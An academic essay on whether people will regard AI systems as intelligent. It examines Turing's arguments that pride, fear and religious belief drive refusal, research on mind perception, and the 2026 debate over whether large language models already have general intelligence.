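# Will humans regard AI systems as intelligent? Pride, threat and religious belief in the recognition of other minds

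## What it means to regard a machine as intelligent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Its best-known products are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in ordinary sentences. They also operate other software and help build their successors. Whether people will accept these systems as intelligent depends partly on what the systems can do, but people may also accept or refuse a machine for reasons that have little to do with the machine.

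Recognition is the act of accepting, in speech or in conduct, that another being is intelligent. It can be mistaken, as when someone recognises a machine that has no intelligence or refuses to recognise one that does. In a 1948 report quoted in the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. He added that two men could watch the same machine and disagree because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour. Their disagreement alone does not show whether the other man is mistaken because he doesn't know the rules, or whether knowing them has led the first to overlook a real ability.

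### Four things a person may grant or withhold

Arguments about machine minds often run together intelligence, understanding, consciousness and moral standing.

Intelligence, in the sense that matters most here, is competence at mental tasks, and general intelligence is competence that is broad and flexible. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, starts from the idea of a system that can do nearly every cognitive task a human can. A pocket calculator does not meet this standard, however well it does arithmetic.

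Understanding means grasping what words and problems are about. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports the view that a computer program, however powerful, only manipulates symbols by formal rules and never connects them with the world. Consciousness is lived experience, and the same work warns that a system might converse intelligently while experiencing nothing.

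A being has moral standing if others are obliged to take its interests into account. Many philosophers link moral standing to consciousness, and in particular to sentience, which *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) defines as having experiences that feel good or bad. But *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who weaken or reject this link, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that certain AI systems may have well-being without being conscious. So a person can think we owe something to a machine without thinking that it feels anything.

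Suppose an accountant gives a language model a client's complicated tax affairs and gets back a sound plan that she had not thought of. She may call the system intelligent because it solved a hard problem that was new to it and could have done as well with a contract or a travel timetable. She may also believe that it has no idea what a tax bill means to a worried client, that it feels nothing while it works, and that deleting the conversation wrongs nobody. These beliefs are consistent if intelligence is competence. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defends a similar position on moral reasoning. It argues that a machine is reasoning if it forms rules, checks them for consistency and generalises from them, and that one can accept this while denying that the machine has an inner life or is a person.

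Other people draw the line elsewhere. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that erasing a machine for good would not be immoral, even if it were enormously intelligent and conscious, because it was never alive. But the essay also quotes the AI researcher Pentti Haikonen, who holds that there can be no intelligence without understanding. Anyone who agrees with Haikonen will think the accountant is using the word "intelligent" loosely. In some disputes about whether a machine is intelligent, both sides agree on what the machine does but disagree on what it takes to count as intelligent.

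In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to equate machine with brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. This standard makes consciousness a condition of thinking. In the best-known reply, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that Jefferson's standard, taken to its extreme, means that the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid this problem in daily life by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing granted that consciousness holds mysteries, but he did not believe that anyone had to solve them before asking whether machines can think.

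### The imitation game

Turing did want to change the question, though. To answer "Can machines think?" one would ordinarily start by defining "machine" and "think". If those words mean what people commonly use them to mean, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing called absurd. Bernardo Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reconstructs a practical reason for his distrust of common usage. In late 1949 Turing had taken part in two rambling debates on mind and machine at Manchester University. The Oxford dictionary of the day gave one sense of "machine" as a set of moving parts "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition "thinking machine" is a contradiction, whatever anyone builds, and one participant in the debates soon quoted the dictionary against him.

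Turing's substitute was the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. It is based on a party game in which a man and a woman exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in a separate room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that has become standard, the second player is a human of either sex, and the interrogator tries to tell which player is the machine.

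In Turing's test, typing and separate rooms hide the body, so the machine isn't judged by its looks. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject, from poetry to chess. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet and then, after a thirty-second pause, gets an addition wrong by a hundred. The test also includes a second player, who is human. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot points out that an interrogator inclined to see minds everywhere will see one behind both sets of answers, so the inclination doesn't help in telling the players apart.

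Turing also specified that the interrogator should be an average person, not an expert on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons. First, Turing thought that experts tend to deny that machines are intelligent, because people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are little tempted to see intelligence in it. Second, if ordinary people mistook a machine for a human, that would mark a change in how the public saw machines.

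Failing the imitation game proves little because, as Turing conceded, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is too unlike human thinking to pass. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out three competing views of what passing proves. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker does, so a machine that passes thinks. Others take passing as good evidence of thinking, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion. Proudfoot argues that for Turing the human response is part of what intelligence is, much as some philosophers hold that being red is partly a matter of looking red to normal observers in normal light.

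Even if Proudfoot is right, what people believe about machines can differ from what is true of them. Only an average interrogator's response counts, under the conditions of the game and with no limit on the questions, so popular opinion outside the game can be wrong in either direction. Gonçalves rejects this reading and takes the 1948 remark as directed against prejudice, which leaves even more room for opinion to be wrong.

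### A forecast about words

In his 1950 paper, Turing made two predictions. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

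The second prediction is about what educated people will say and what they will accept without objection, which the game does not measure. The interrogator has to identify which player is human, and nobody asks whether the machine thinks. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that judges in a 2025 experiment took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. In doing so they did not call it intelligent, and some might well have refused to once told what it was.

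Gonçalves (in the 2024 article) holds that the two predictions are one, and that the talk of percentages was a vivid way of describing a culture in which thinking machines have become commonplace. Two years earlier, in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot had argued against Shlomo Danziger's reading of Turing, on which a machine is intelligent once society sees it as such. She pointed out that Turing dismissed opinion polls as absurd, and that in a 1952 radio discussion he foresaw people watching a machine succeed and replying, "I wouldn't call it thinking". The 1952 remark is also hard to reconcile with the idea that success in the game and a change in public speech are the same event. Whatever Turing intended, a machine may pass while educated opinion stays the same, and people may start talking of thinking machines long before any machine passes, often meaning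 no more by it than a driver who says the satnav is thinking. Only evidence about usage and opinion can show whether the forecast about words came true.

### Agency and experience

Psychologists gather evidence of that kind in research on mind perception, the study of how people judge what other minds there are and what those minds can do. An attribution is a single judgement that something has a given mental capacity. Until 2007 most researchers assumed that attributions lay on a single scale, from no mind to a full one. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested that assumption with 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, among them a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or on one personal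 judgement, such as which character they liked more.

The researchers looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found that 18 capacities reduced to two dimensions. They named one experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage, and the other agency, which included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises the result for Kismet as moderate agency and low experience.

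Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), while experience was only weakly related to punishment (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character was much more closely related to experience (0.85) than to agency (0.26). People could therefore hold a machine responsible for what it does and still have no qualms about switching it off.

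Agency corresponds only roughly to intelligence, which was not among the 18 capacities that Gray and colleagues studied. The study's supplement lists how closely each capacity tracked each dimension. Self-control tracked agency much more closely than experience (0.97 against 0.18), but thought tracked experience (0.68) almost as closely as agency (0.73). Part of that overlap may come from the choice of characters, since apart from God and the robot, nearly every character that can think can also feel. The robot is also a poor stand-in for a language model, because it communicated by gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles" and could not hold a conversation. Later researchers have not agreed on two dimensions, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites studies that find one, two or three. The distinction between agency and experience is still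 useful, because people who give a machine a low score for feeling are not necessarily denying that it is intelligent.

### What people say, what they do and what experts defend

Survey answers are the most direct measure of recognition, but also the easiest to misread. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked participants, for example, to rate from 0 to 100 how far generative AI systems can experience physical or emotional pain. Two such questions made up a score for experience, and two others made up a score for agency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Even a slight degree counts towards that result, and respondents who think ChatGPT is somewhat conscious may still not think it is very intelligent.

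How people behave toward a machine is another measure of whether they regard it as intelligent, and it can differ from what they say when asked. *Perceived AGI* (2026) recounts decades of experiments, under the heading "computers are social actors", which found that people automatically apply human social rules to computers. Thanking a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes about it. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* points to evidence that social treatment of machines goes with automatic humanising of them and not with the explicit kind. Behaviour can also reveal more than speech. A manager who calls a system a mere tool, but lets it make decisions she would once have left to a senior colleague, is crediting it with a good deal of intelligence.

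Experts who publish have to give reasons that others can attack. When Chen and colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence, philosophers attacked their reasons at once in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Such exchanges are the place to find out whether recognition is justified, but they are a bad guide to how common it is. The people who write are few and self-selected, and experts may be inclined to refuse recognition, as Turing suspected. His forecast was also about educated opinion at large, which can't be judged from a handful of published arguments.

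There are three competing views of how people judge whether AI is intelligent. One holds that people refuse to call machines intelligent out of pride, fear and religious belief, motives that Turing suspected in his own opponents. Another holds that refusal is good reasoning. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, argues that how a machine came to produce its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it is not bias. The third holds that people more often make the opposite mistake through anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human mental traits to things that are not human, and credit a machine with a mind based on little more than fluent talk.

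## The view that people refuse out of pride, fear and religious belief

Turing made this case before he thought of the imitation game. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he described the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research institute. He divided the people who would work with it into "masters", who would plan its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards, and he expected the machine to take over the work of both in time. But he thought the masters might not let it take theirs, and might surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion.

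These masters may know that a computer could do their job and hide it. A year later, Turing described people who cannot admit the possibility even to themselves. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the laboratory that he never published, he listed five objections to the idea of an intelligent machine and attributed the first two to emotion. Objection (a) was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". He wrote that intellectuals showed it as much as other people, since "they have more to lose". Objection (b) was a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", a reference to Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth.

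Turing called both objections "purely emotional" and saw no real need to refute them. He doubted that argument would persuade anyone who held them, but thought that producing the machines would probably have some effect.

Only the first of these two objections is plainly a reason to expect people to refuse to regard machines as intelligent. Someone who can't bear the thought of a rival has a motive to deny that a machine is intelligent, or ever could be. Someone who thinks it irreverent to try to build an intelligent machine may well believe that the attempt would succeed.

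### Heads in the sand

Two years later Turing gave the religious objection a form that does deny machine thought. It held that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls only to human beings, so no animal or machine can think. He answered it partly on its own terms, by asking why God should not be free to give a soul to a machine. He then turned to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we had better hope and believe they are impossible. Turing remarked that people seldom say this openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He said we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, so that we cannot lose our "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, because they value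 thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection did not deserve a refutation and suggested that its holders needed consolation instead, perhaps from the idea of the transmigration of souls.

Turing linked the two objections, writing that the theological argument clearly owes its popularity to the same wish to be superior. If so, faith is not an independent cause of refusal, and religious people who deny that machines think are mostly expressing the same pride as everyone else, but in religious terms. Turing offered no evidence for this. The doctrine of the soul is also far older than the computer, and a person may hold it for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals.

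*Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing's BBC radio talk of May 1951, goes through the rational arguments for and against thinking machines and then turns to the "irrational arguments". Turing told his listeners that many people strongly oppose the idea "simply because they do not like" it. A machine that thinks might think better than we do, he said, and even if we kept it under control by switching off the power at the right moments, we would feel humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might one day overtake us. Hardly anyone disputes that possibility, he said, but nobody worries about it because we have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer. He also said that speakers on the subject often close with a "grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good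 English or smoking a pipe, but he declined to offer one himself.

Turing returned to the masters' worry in another 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. On this account, the fear produces opposition whether or not it is well founded.

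At least one of Turing's opponents came close to stating the objection openly. In the 1949 lecture in which he demanded that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion, Jefferson warned that the idea of thinking machines "erodes religious beliefs that have been mainstays of social conduct" and lends itself to harmful political dogmas. Both complaints are about the consequences of people accepting the idea, which have no bearing on whether it is true. But Jefferson's sonnet argument was about machines themselves, and Turing answered it.

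In the 1950 paper, Turing attributed much of the disbelief to ordinary generalisation. People have seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines are like that by nature. Turing thought the sample was too small to support this conclusion, but the mistake doesn't involve wounded pride. In the radio talk, he named the best reason for refusing to call computers brains, which was that nobody yet knew how to program one to behave like a brain. He said he was "in full agreement" with this. Turing did the most to establish the charge of pride, but he applied it to only some of the refusals he met and never estimated what share.

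### Rivalry and the word "intelligent"

Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treated intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted in their 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. If this is right, we can ask how well a machine does arithmetic, plays chess or holds a conversation without having to find the point at which it becomes intelligent. It may far surpass any human at one of these and be unable to do another at all.

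Armer also discussed rivalry as a source of hostility to the idea that machines can be intelligent. A person might, for instance, feel threatened when people call a machine "intelligent" but not when they call the same machine a "problem solver".

The machine's abilities can't explain the difference in her reaction, since they are the same under both names. She could say that "intelligent" claims more than "problem solver", so she can accept the second and doubt the first. That would be a reason to find the word inaccurate, but it wouldn't explain why she finds it threatening. If many people reacted as she does, changing one word in a survey could change its result.

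Armer's continuum also somewhat weakens the rivalry argument. Someone who ranks intelligence on a single scale gives up first place by admitting that a machine is more intelligent. If intelligence has many dimensions, the same person can concede chess and mathematics and keep first place in whatever matters most. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes a similar shift. As automation spread and computers seemed to blur the boundary between people and machines, writers looked for another essence of humanity and moved it from intelligence to emotion. Wounded pride could explain this shift, but people who have made it no longer have much reason to deny that machines are intelligent, because they no longer base their worth on intelligence.

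Hong's history also suggests that fear can push people towards recognising machines as intelligent, as well as away from it. Commentators of the 1960s worried that thinking machines would damage the human ego, and many expected worse. In Felicia Lamport's comic poem of 1961, the machines are "outwitting their masters", and in the film *Colossus* (1970) a computer takes over the world. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that machines with some degree of thought might win a nuclear war game at the cost of human survival. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection requires a person who copes with an alarming idea by disbelieving it, but these people were frightened because they credited machines with a great deal of intelligence, in some cases far more than any machine of the time had.

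Later computer scientists have repeated the diagnosis, mostly in passing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an interviewer in 1998 that the field arouses strong emotional reactions. Michael Kearns suggested to a newspaper in 2004 that people may be trying to preserve a special role for humans. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, looks back on more than fifty years of public opinion about AI, in which people called it impossible, horrendous, negligible and a joke. Swings that wide suggest that something besides evidence was moving opinion, though the machines also changed a great deal in that time, and McCorduck, a historian of the field, does not attribute the swings to pride. All three were well-placed observers, but they were close to the field whose critics they were explaining, and none of them measured how often pride determines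 people's judgments about AI.

### The argument in steps

Nobody in this line of writers set the argument out formally. Assembled from Turing and Armer, it runs as follows.

1. Many people value the belief that humans are the most intelligent beings there are. Some also depend on it for their income or standing, or hold a faith that seems to require it.
2. To admit that a machine is intelligent would damage or threaten these things.
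3. When an admission would be costly, people tend to avoid it by ignoring evidence, demanding more of it or changing what counts.
4. So many people will refuse to call a machine intelligent on evidence that would have satisfied them if they had nothing to lose.
5. Their refusal is therefore poor evidence that the machine is not intelligent.

Step 4 describes motivated denial, which is refusing to credit another being with a mind, whatever the evidence, because admitting it would be unpleasant or against one's interests. The argument depends most on step 3, a claim about human psychology for which Turing offered no systematic evidence. Step 2 is weaker than it looks because, as Armer's continuum and Hong's history illustrate, people who locate human worth in feeling or kindness can admit that a machine is clever with little threat to that worth.

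The argument also leaves open how long the refusal will last. In 1950 Turing wrote that people who held the theological and "heads in the sand" objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria". Yet in 1948 he had expected working machines to have some effect on such people, and in the 1950 paper he also predicted that educated opinion would come to accept machine intelligence by the end of the century. These statements fit together most naturally if he thought that argument would not change people's minds but living among the machines for a while would. If that is what he meant, the view predicts a delay in recognition rather than permanent refusal, with a longer delay for people who have more at stake.

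### What a bad motive can and cannot show

Even if people refuse to call machines intelligent purely because they can't stand the idea, the machines might still not be intelligent. A man who dislikes his neighbour may be right that the neighbour is a thief. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and anyone who argues that machines must be intelligent because people deny it out of pride commits it. Jefferson may have cared more about religion and social order than about sonnets, but his motives don't change the answer to his question of whether a machine that writes without feeling anything is really thinking.

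Step 5 avoids the fallacy because it makes a smaller claim, about how much we learn from someone's refusal. Suppose that a panel of experts whose livelihoods depend on the answer would reject 95 per cent of unintelligent machines and 90 per cent of intelligent ones. If they reject a machine about which we previously had no idea either way, the chance that it is unintelligent rises from 50 per cent to about 51, so we learn almost nothing from their verdict. If the same machine were rejected by a disinterested panel that rejects 95 per cent of unintelligent machines but only 10 per cent of intelligent ones, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a motive can strip a verdict of its value as evidence without turning it into evidence for the other side.

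Even that applies only to verdicts given without reasons. When experts with a stake in the answer publish their reasons, others can check them directly, and the experts' motives matter only as grounds for checking carefully.

Anyone who discounts sceptics' views because of their motives should discount enthusiasts' views too. People who build machines, sell them or have predicted their success have pride and money at stake in machines being judged intelligent. Turing admitted his own partiality when he told his radio audience that he would explain the various points of view "though not altogether impartially".

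The charge is also hard to apply to a particular person. To say that someone is denying the evidence out of pride, one has to know that the same evidence would have persuaded them if nothing had been at stake, and usually nobody knows this. The person may have high standards for everything, or may have noticed a real defect in the machine. Because individual cases seldom settle the question, support for the view has to come from patterns across many people.

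### Five predictions

If motivated denial is common, the people with the most to lose from intelligent machines should be the most likely to deny that machines are intelligent. Turing moved towards this view over time. In 1948 he thought intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone else to accept machine intelligence, but by 1950 he expected them to be especially unwilling. But people with much to lose often know a lot about the subject, and Turing also thought that knowing how a machine works makes people less inclined to call it intelligent. A fair comparison needs people who understand the machine equally well but have different amounts to lose, such as two translators with the same training, one of whom retires next month and the other in thirty years.

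If this view is right, people should also be less willing to call a machine intelligent when they feel more threatened by it. One form of the threat is what psychologists call distinctiveness threat, the discomfort people feel when something else appears to share what they thought set humans apart. An experimenter can give everyone the same account of what a machine has done, remind a random half of them that it endangers human uniqueness or jobs, and then ask everyone how intelligent it is. The reminder must not add information about the machine's abilities. Telling people that a program will replace lawyers also tells them that it is good at law, which is a sound reason to rate it higher and could hide any denial. Threat might even make people more willing to call a machine intelligent, as the frightened writers of the 1960s suggest.

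A third consequence is that standards should rise after each success. Once a machine had managed a task that people accepted as a sign of intelligence, they would decide that the task had never required intelligence. This tendency is known as the AI effect. Gonçalves describes what may be an early case. Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected and demanded mastery of human language. The case fits the prediction poorly, because no machine played good chess in 1949, and Jefferson and Polanyi may never have thought chess a good test. Confirming the prediction would require the same people to accept a test beforehand and reject it afterwards, without having learned anything that discredits it. That last condition is hard to meet, since a machine's success often reveals how a task can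 be done. Turing noticed that when he described a method by which a machine might do something supposedly human, his listeners tended to find the method "really rather base". They may have been protecting their pride, or they may have learned that the task was easier than it looked.

The argument is not specific to computers, so people who benefit from denying a mind should also deny the minds of animals they eat or put to work and of human beings they exploit. Turing named the pig and the rat alongside the machine as possible rivals, and thought we were calm about them only because they had made so little progress. Evidence of self-serving denial in these other cases would make it more plausible that people also deny the minds of machines for this reason, but would not show that they do. If such denial turned out to be rare in all the other cases, that would count heavily against the view,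 because it would then depend on a kind of pride that only computers offend.

If the view is right, religious believers should also deny machine intelligence more often than other people do. Turing linked the popularity of the theological argument to the wish for human superiority. If that wish explains the argument's popularity, believers and unbelievers who care equally about human superiority should give much the same answers about machines, and any remaining difference would point to the doctrine itself. Survey researchers would also have to ask separately whether machines can think and whether anyone ought to build them, because a believer who thinks building them is irreverent, like the one in Turing's 1948 report, could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

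## The view that refusal rests on good reasons

A person with nothing to lose from intelligent machines may still refuse to call them intelligent because she finds the evidence unconvincing. The fullest recent debate over whether she would be right began in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. Critics replied over the following months on philosophy blogs and in *Nature*.

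### The case that the machines qualify

Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). They set no exact threshold, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. Johnson reports that they do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and do not require a machine to work the way a brain does.

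Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, reasoning from the facts to whatever best accounts for them. If a new coworker solves hard problems, explains her solutions and copes with unfamiliar questions, we conclude that she is intelligent without looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the same standard, and they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation of the kind that Turing's imitation game tests. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and added that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

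Anyone who accepts such evidence from a person but rejects it from a machine therefore has to name a relevant difference between them. Chen and colleagues think many of the differences usually named are accidents of human biology, and that critics who insist on them show anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating the human way of being intelligent as the only way. Belkin also said the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism. This is close to Turing's diagnosis, but the charge of bias doesn't depend on it, because a calm critic can also mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement of intelligence.

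### What language models may lack

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it, and so must fail on truly new problems. That prediction has held up badly. Models have written proofs for new olympiad problems and for some of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the Erdős proofs came from rapid search through known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. That was a fair description of those early results, but later in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that leading mathematicians had pursued for decades, so a lack of attention can't explain why those had stayed unproved. The systems may still be recombining known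 techniques, as most human mathematicians do.

Some critics make the same point in statistical terms, saying that language models interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, accepts this but adds that most of what humans do, even in science, is interpolation too. Another doubts that the distinction helps at all, because a language model represents text in a space with so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples.

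The other half of the parrot charge, that models do not understand, does not imply that they will fail at any particular task. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that van Rooij and Guest call current AI systems "decoys", because psychologists may mistake success at a task for human-like cognition. Their warning is sound, but it counts against the claim that machines think as we do, which Chen and colleagues do not make.

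Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that developers train systems on the benchmarks meant to measure them, or on close imitations, so high scores may be a poor guide to how a system performs elsewhere. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that the available benchmarks do not cover everything general intelligence requires. These are good reasons to discount test scores, but they have less force against evidence from work outside tests, and that evidence has changed. Agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can now complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day.

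**World models.** Another objection is that language models have no inner representation of the world outside text. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen under different conditions. For example, a system that can say what happens to a chocolate bar left on a dashboard in July, and what would have happened to it in January, has a world model. On Daily Nous, Ali Hasan remarked that their reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which they do not address.

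Other critics look for failures that a world model would prevent. A contributor to Leiter Reports cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew good possums but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A contributor who works on computer vision replied that developers had probably attached separately trained vision systems to their language models, and that better engineering would fix the problem. Another cited studies of networks' internal workings, which give mixed evidence on whether the networks contain systematic world models. Evidence can settle this dispute, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.

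**Bodies.** Chen and colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that serious critics think general intelligence requires a being to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life. They do not demand a human body. Daniel Story pointed out that some of the human cognitive tasks in Chen and colleagues' starting definition involve controlling one's movements, so the alien on the radio might not meet it.

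Story's point shows that the comment's definition needs repair. Conner's point was stronger against chatbots than it is against agents. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again, so it adapts to feedback, even if its surroundings are software. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. That is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to surpass humanity, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine can match one person, which is all that Chen and colleagues claim.

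The comment concedes that language models do not form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, treated as a source that gives accurate answers only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports finds the comparison unconvincing, because somebody has to decide what is worth doing in a new situation. If the user always decides, the contributor argues, then the general intelligence belongs to the user and the machine is a versatile tool.

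Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote early in 2026 that language models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks. This no longer describes the best agents well, since they can pursue a task for many hours, set intermediate goals and abandon approaches that fail. A person still usually sets the final goal, but an accountant's clients also choose her problems, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for it. A critic can answer that she could choose her own problems if she wanted to. Perhaps a machine could too. Another contributor to Leiter Reports points out that companies have strong safety reasons not to sell products that develop their own goals. If that is why current systems lack independent goals, the lack results from a product decision and is weak evidence of a limit in the technology.

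Children learn to speak from far fewer examples than a language model needs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) sets out the linguist Noam Chomsky's version of this objection, that children are born with a capacity for language while the models only predict patterns in vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that the gap is too large for this comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while a model merely accumulates data.

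This objection is stronger than the chess example suggests. Learning quickly from little evidence is itself a mental ability, and we would think less of a pupil who needed a thousand times as many lessons as her classmates, whatever her final marks. But a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples within one conversation. It usually can't keep what it has learned afterwards, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts this lack of persistent learning among the real differences between these systems and people.

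Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, an error engineers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer that humans also have false memories and biases and assert them confidently. Critics on Daily Nous replied that the errors are of different kinds, and that a philosophy professor can usually tell you the limits of her knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the critics. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was scarce or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give firm answers.

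A system that can't tell when it is guessing lacks something valuable, but it isn't obvious that it lacks general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject. If they are right, a foolish answer does not by itself disprove general intelligence. A high IQ score doesn't prove it either, because in humans such scores may go with wider abilities that a machine need not have.

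### The look-up table

Better engineering might remove every fault described so far, but Maudlin's objection would apply even to a machine that answered perfectly. He argues that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that Turing's test can set by keyboard, because it would store a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. Nobody would call the table intelligent, though the people who wrote it might be. So good answers cannot define intelligence, or even be a sufficient test of it.

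Maudlin then responds to the charge of bias. He says we start from our own case and call others intelligent when we have reason to think they are doing something like what we do, in a similar enough way. Knowing that a human brain produced an answer without help from a phone is therefore relevant evidence, as is knowing that a team of engineers built the thing that produced it. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A glance is enough in a grocer's shop, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations and that you might be looking at one. An inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know, so it may support calling a person intelligent without supporting the same conclusion about a machine that behaves identically. Maudlin would give more credit to an alien made of silicon, because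 it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so he isn't favouring humans or even life on Earth.

The classic version of the table comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further reply, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever remark it makes, such as a pun, is one that a programmer thought of.

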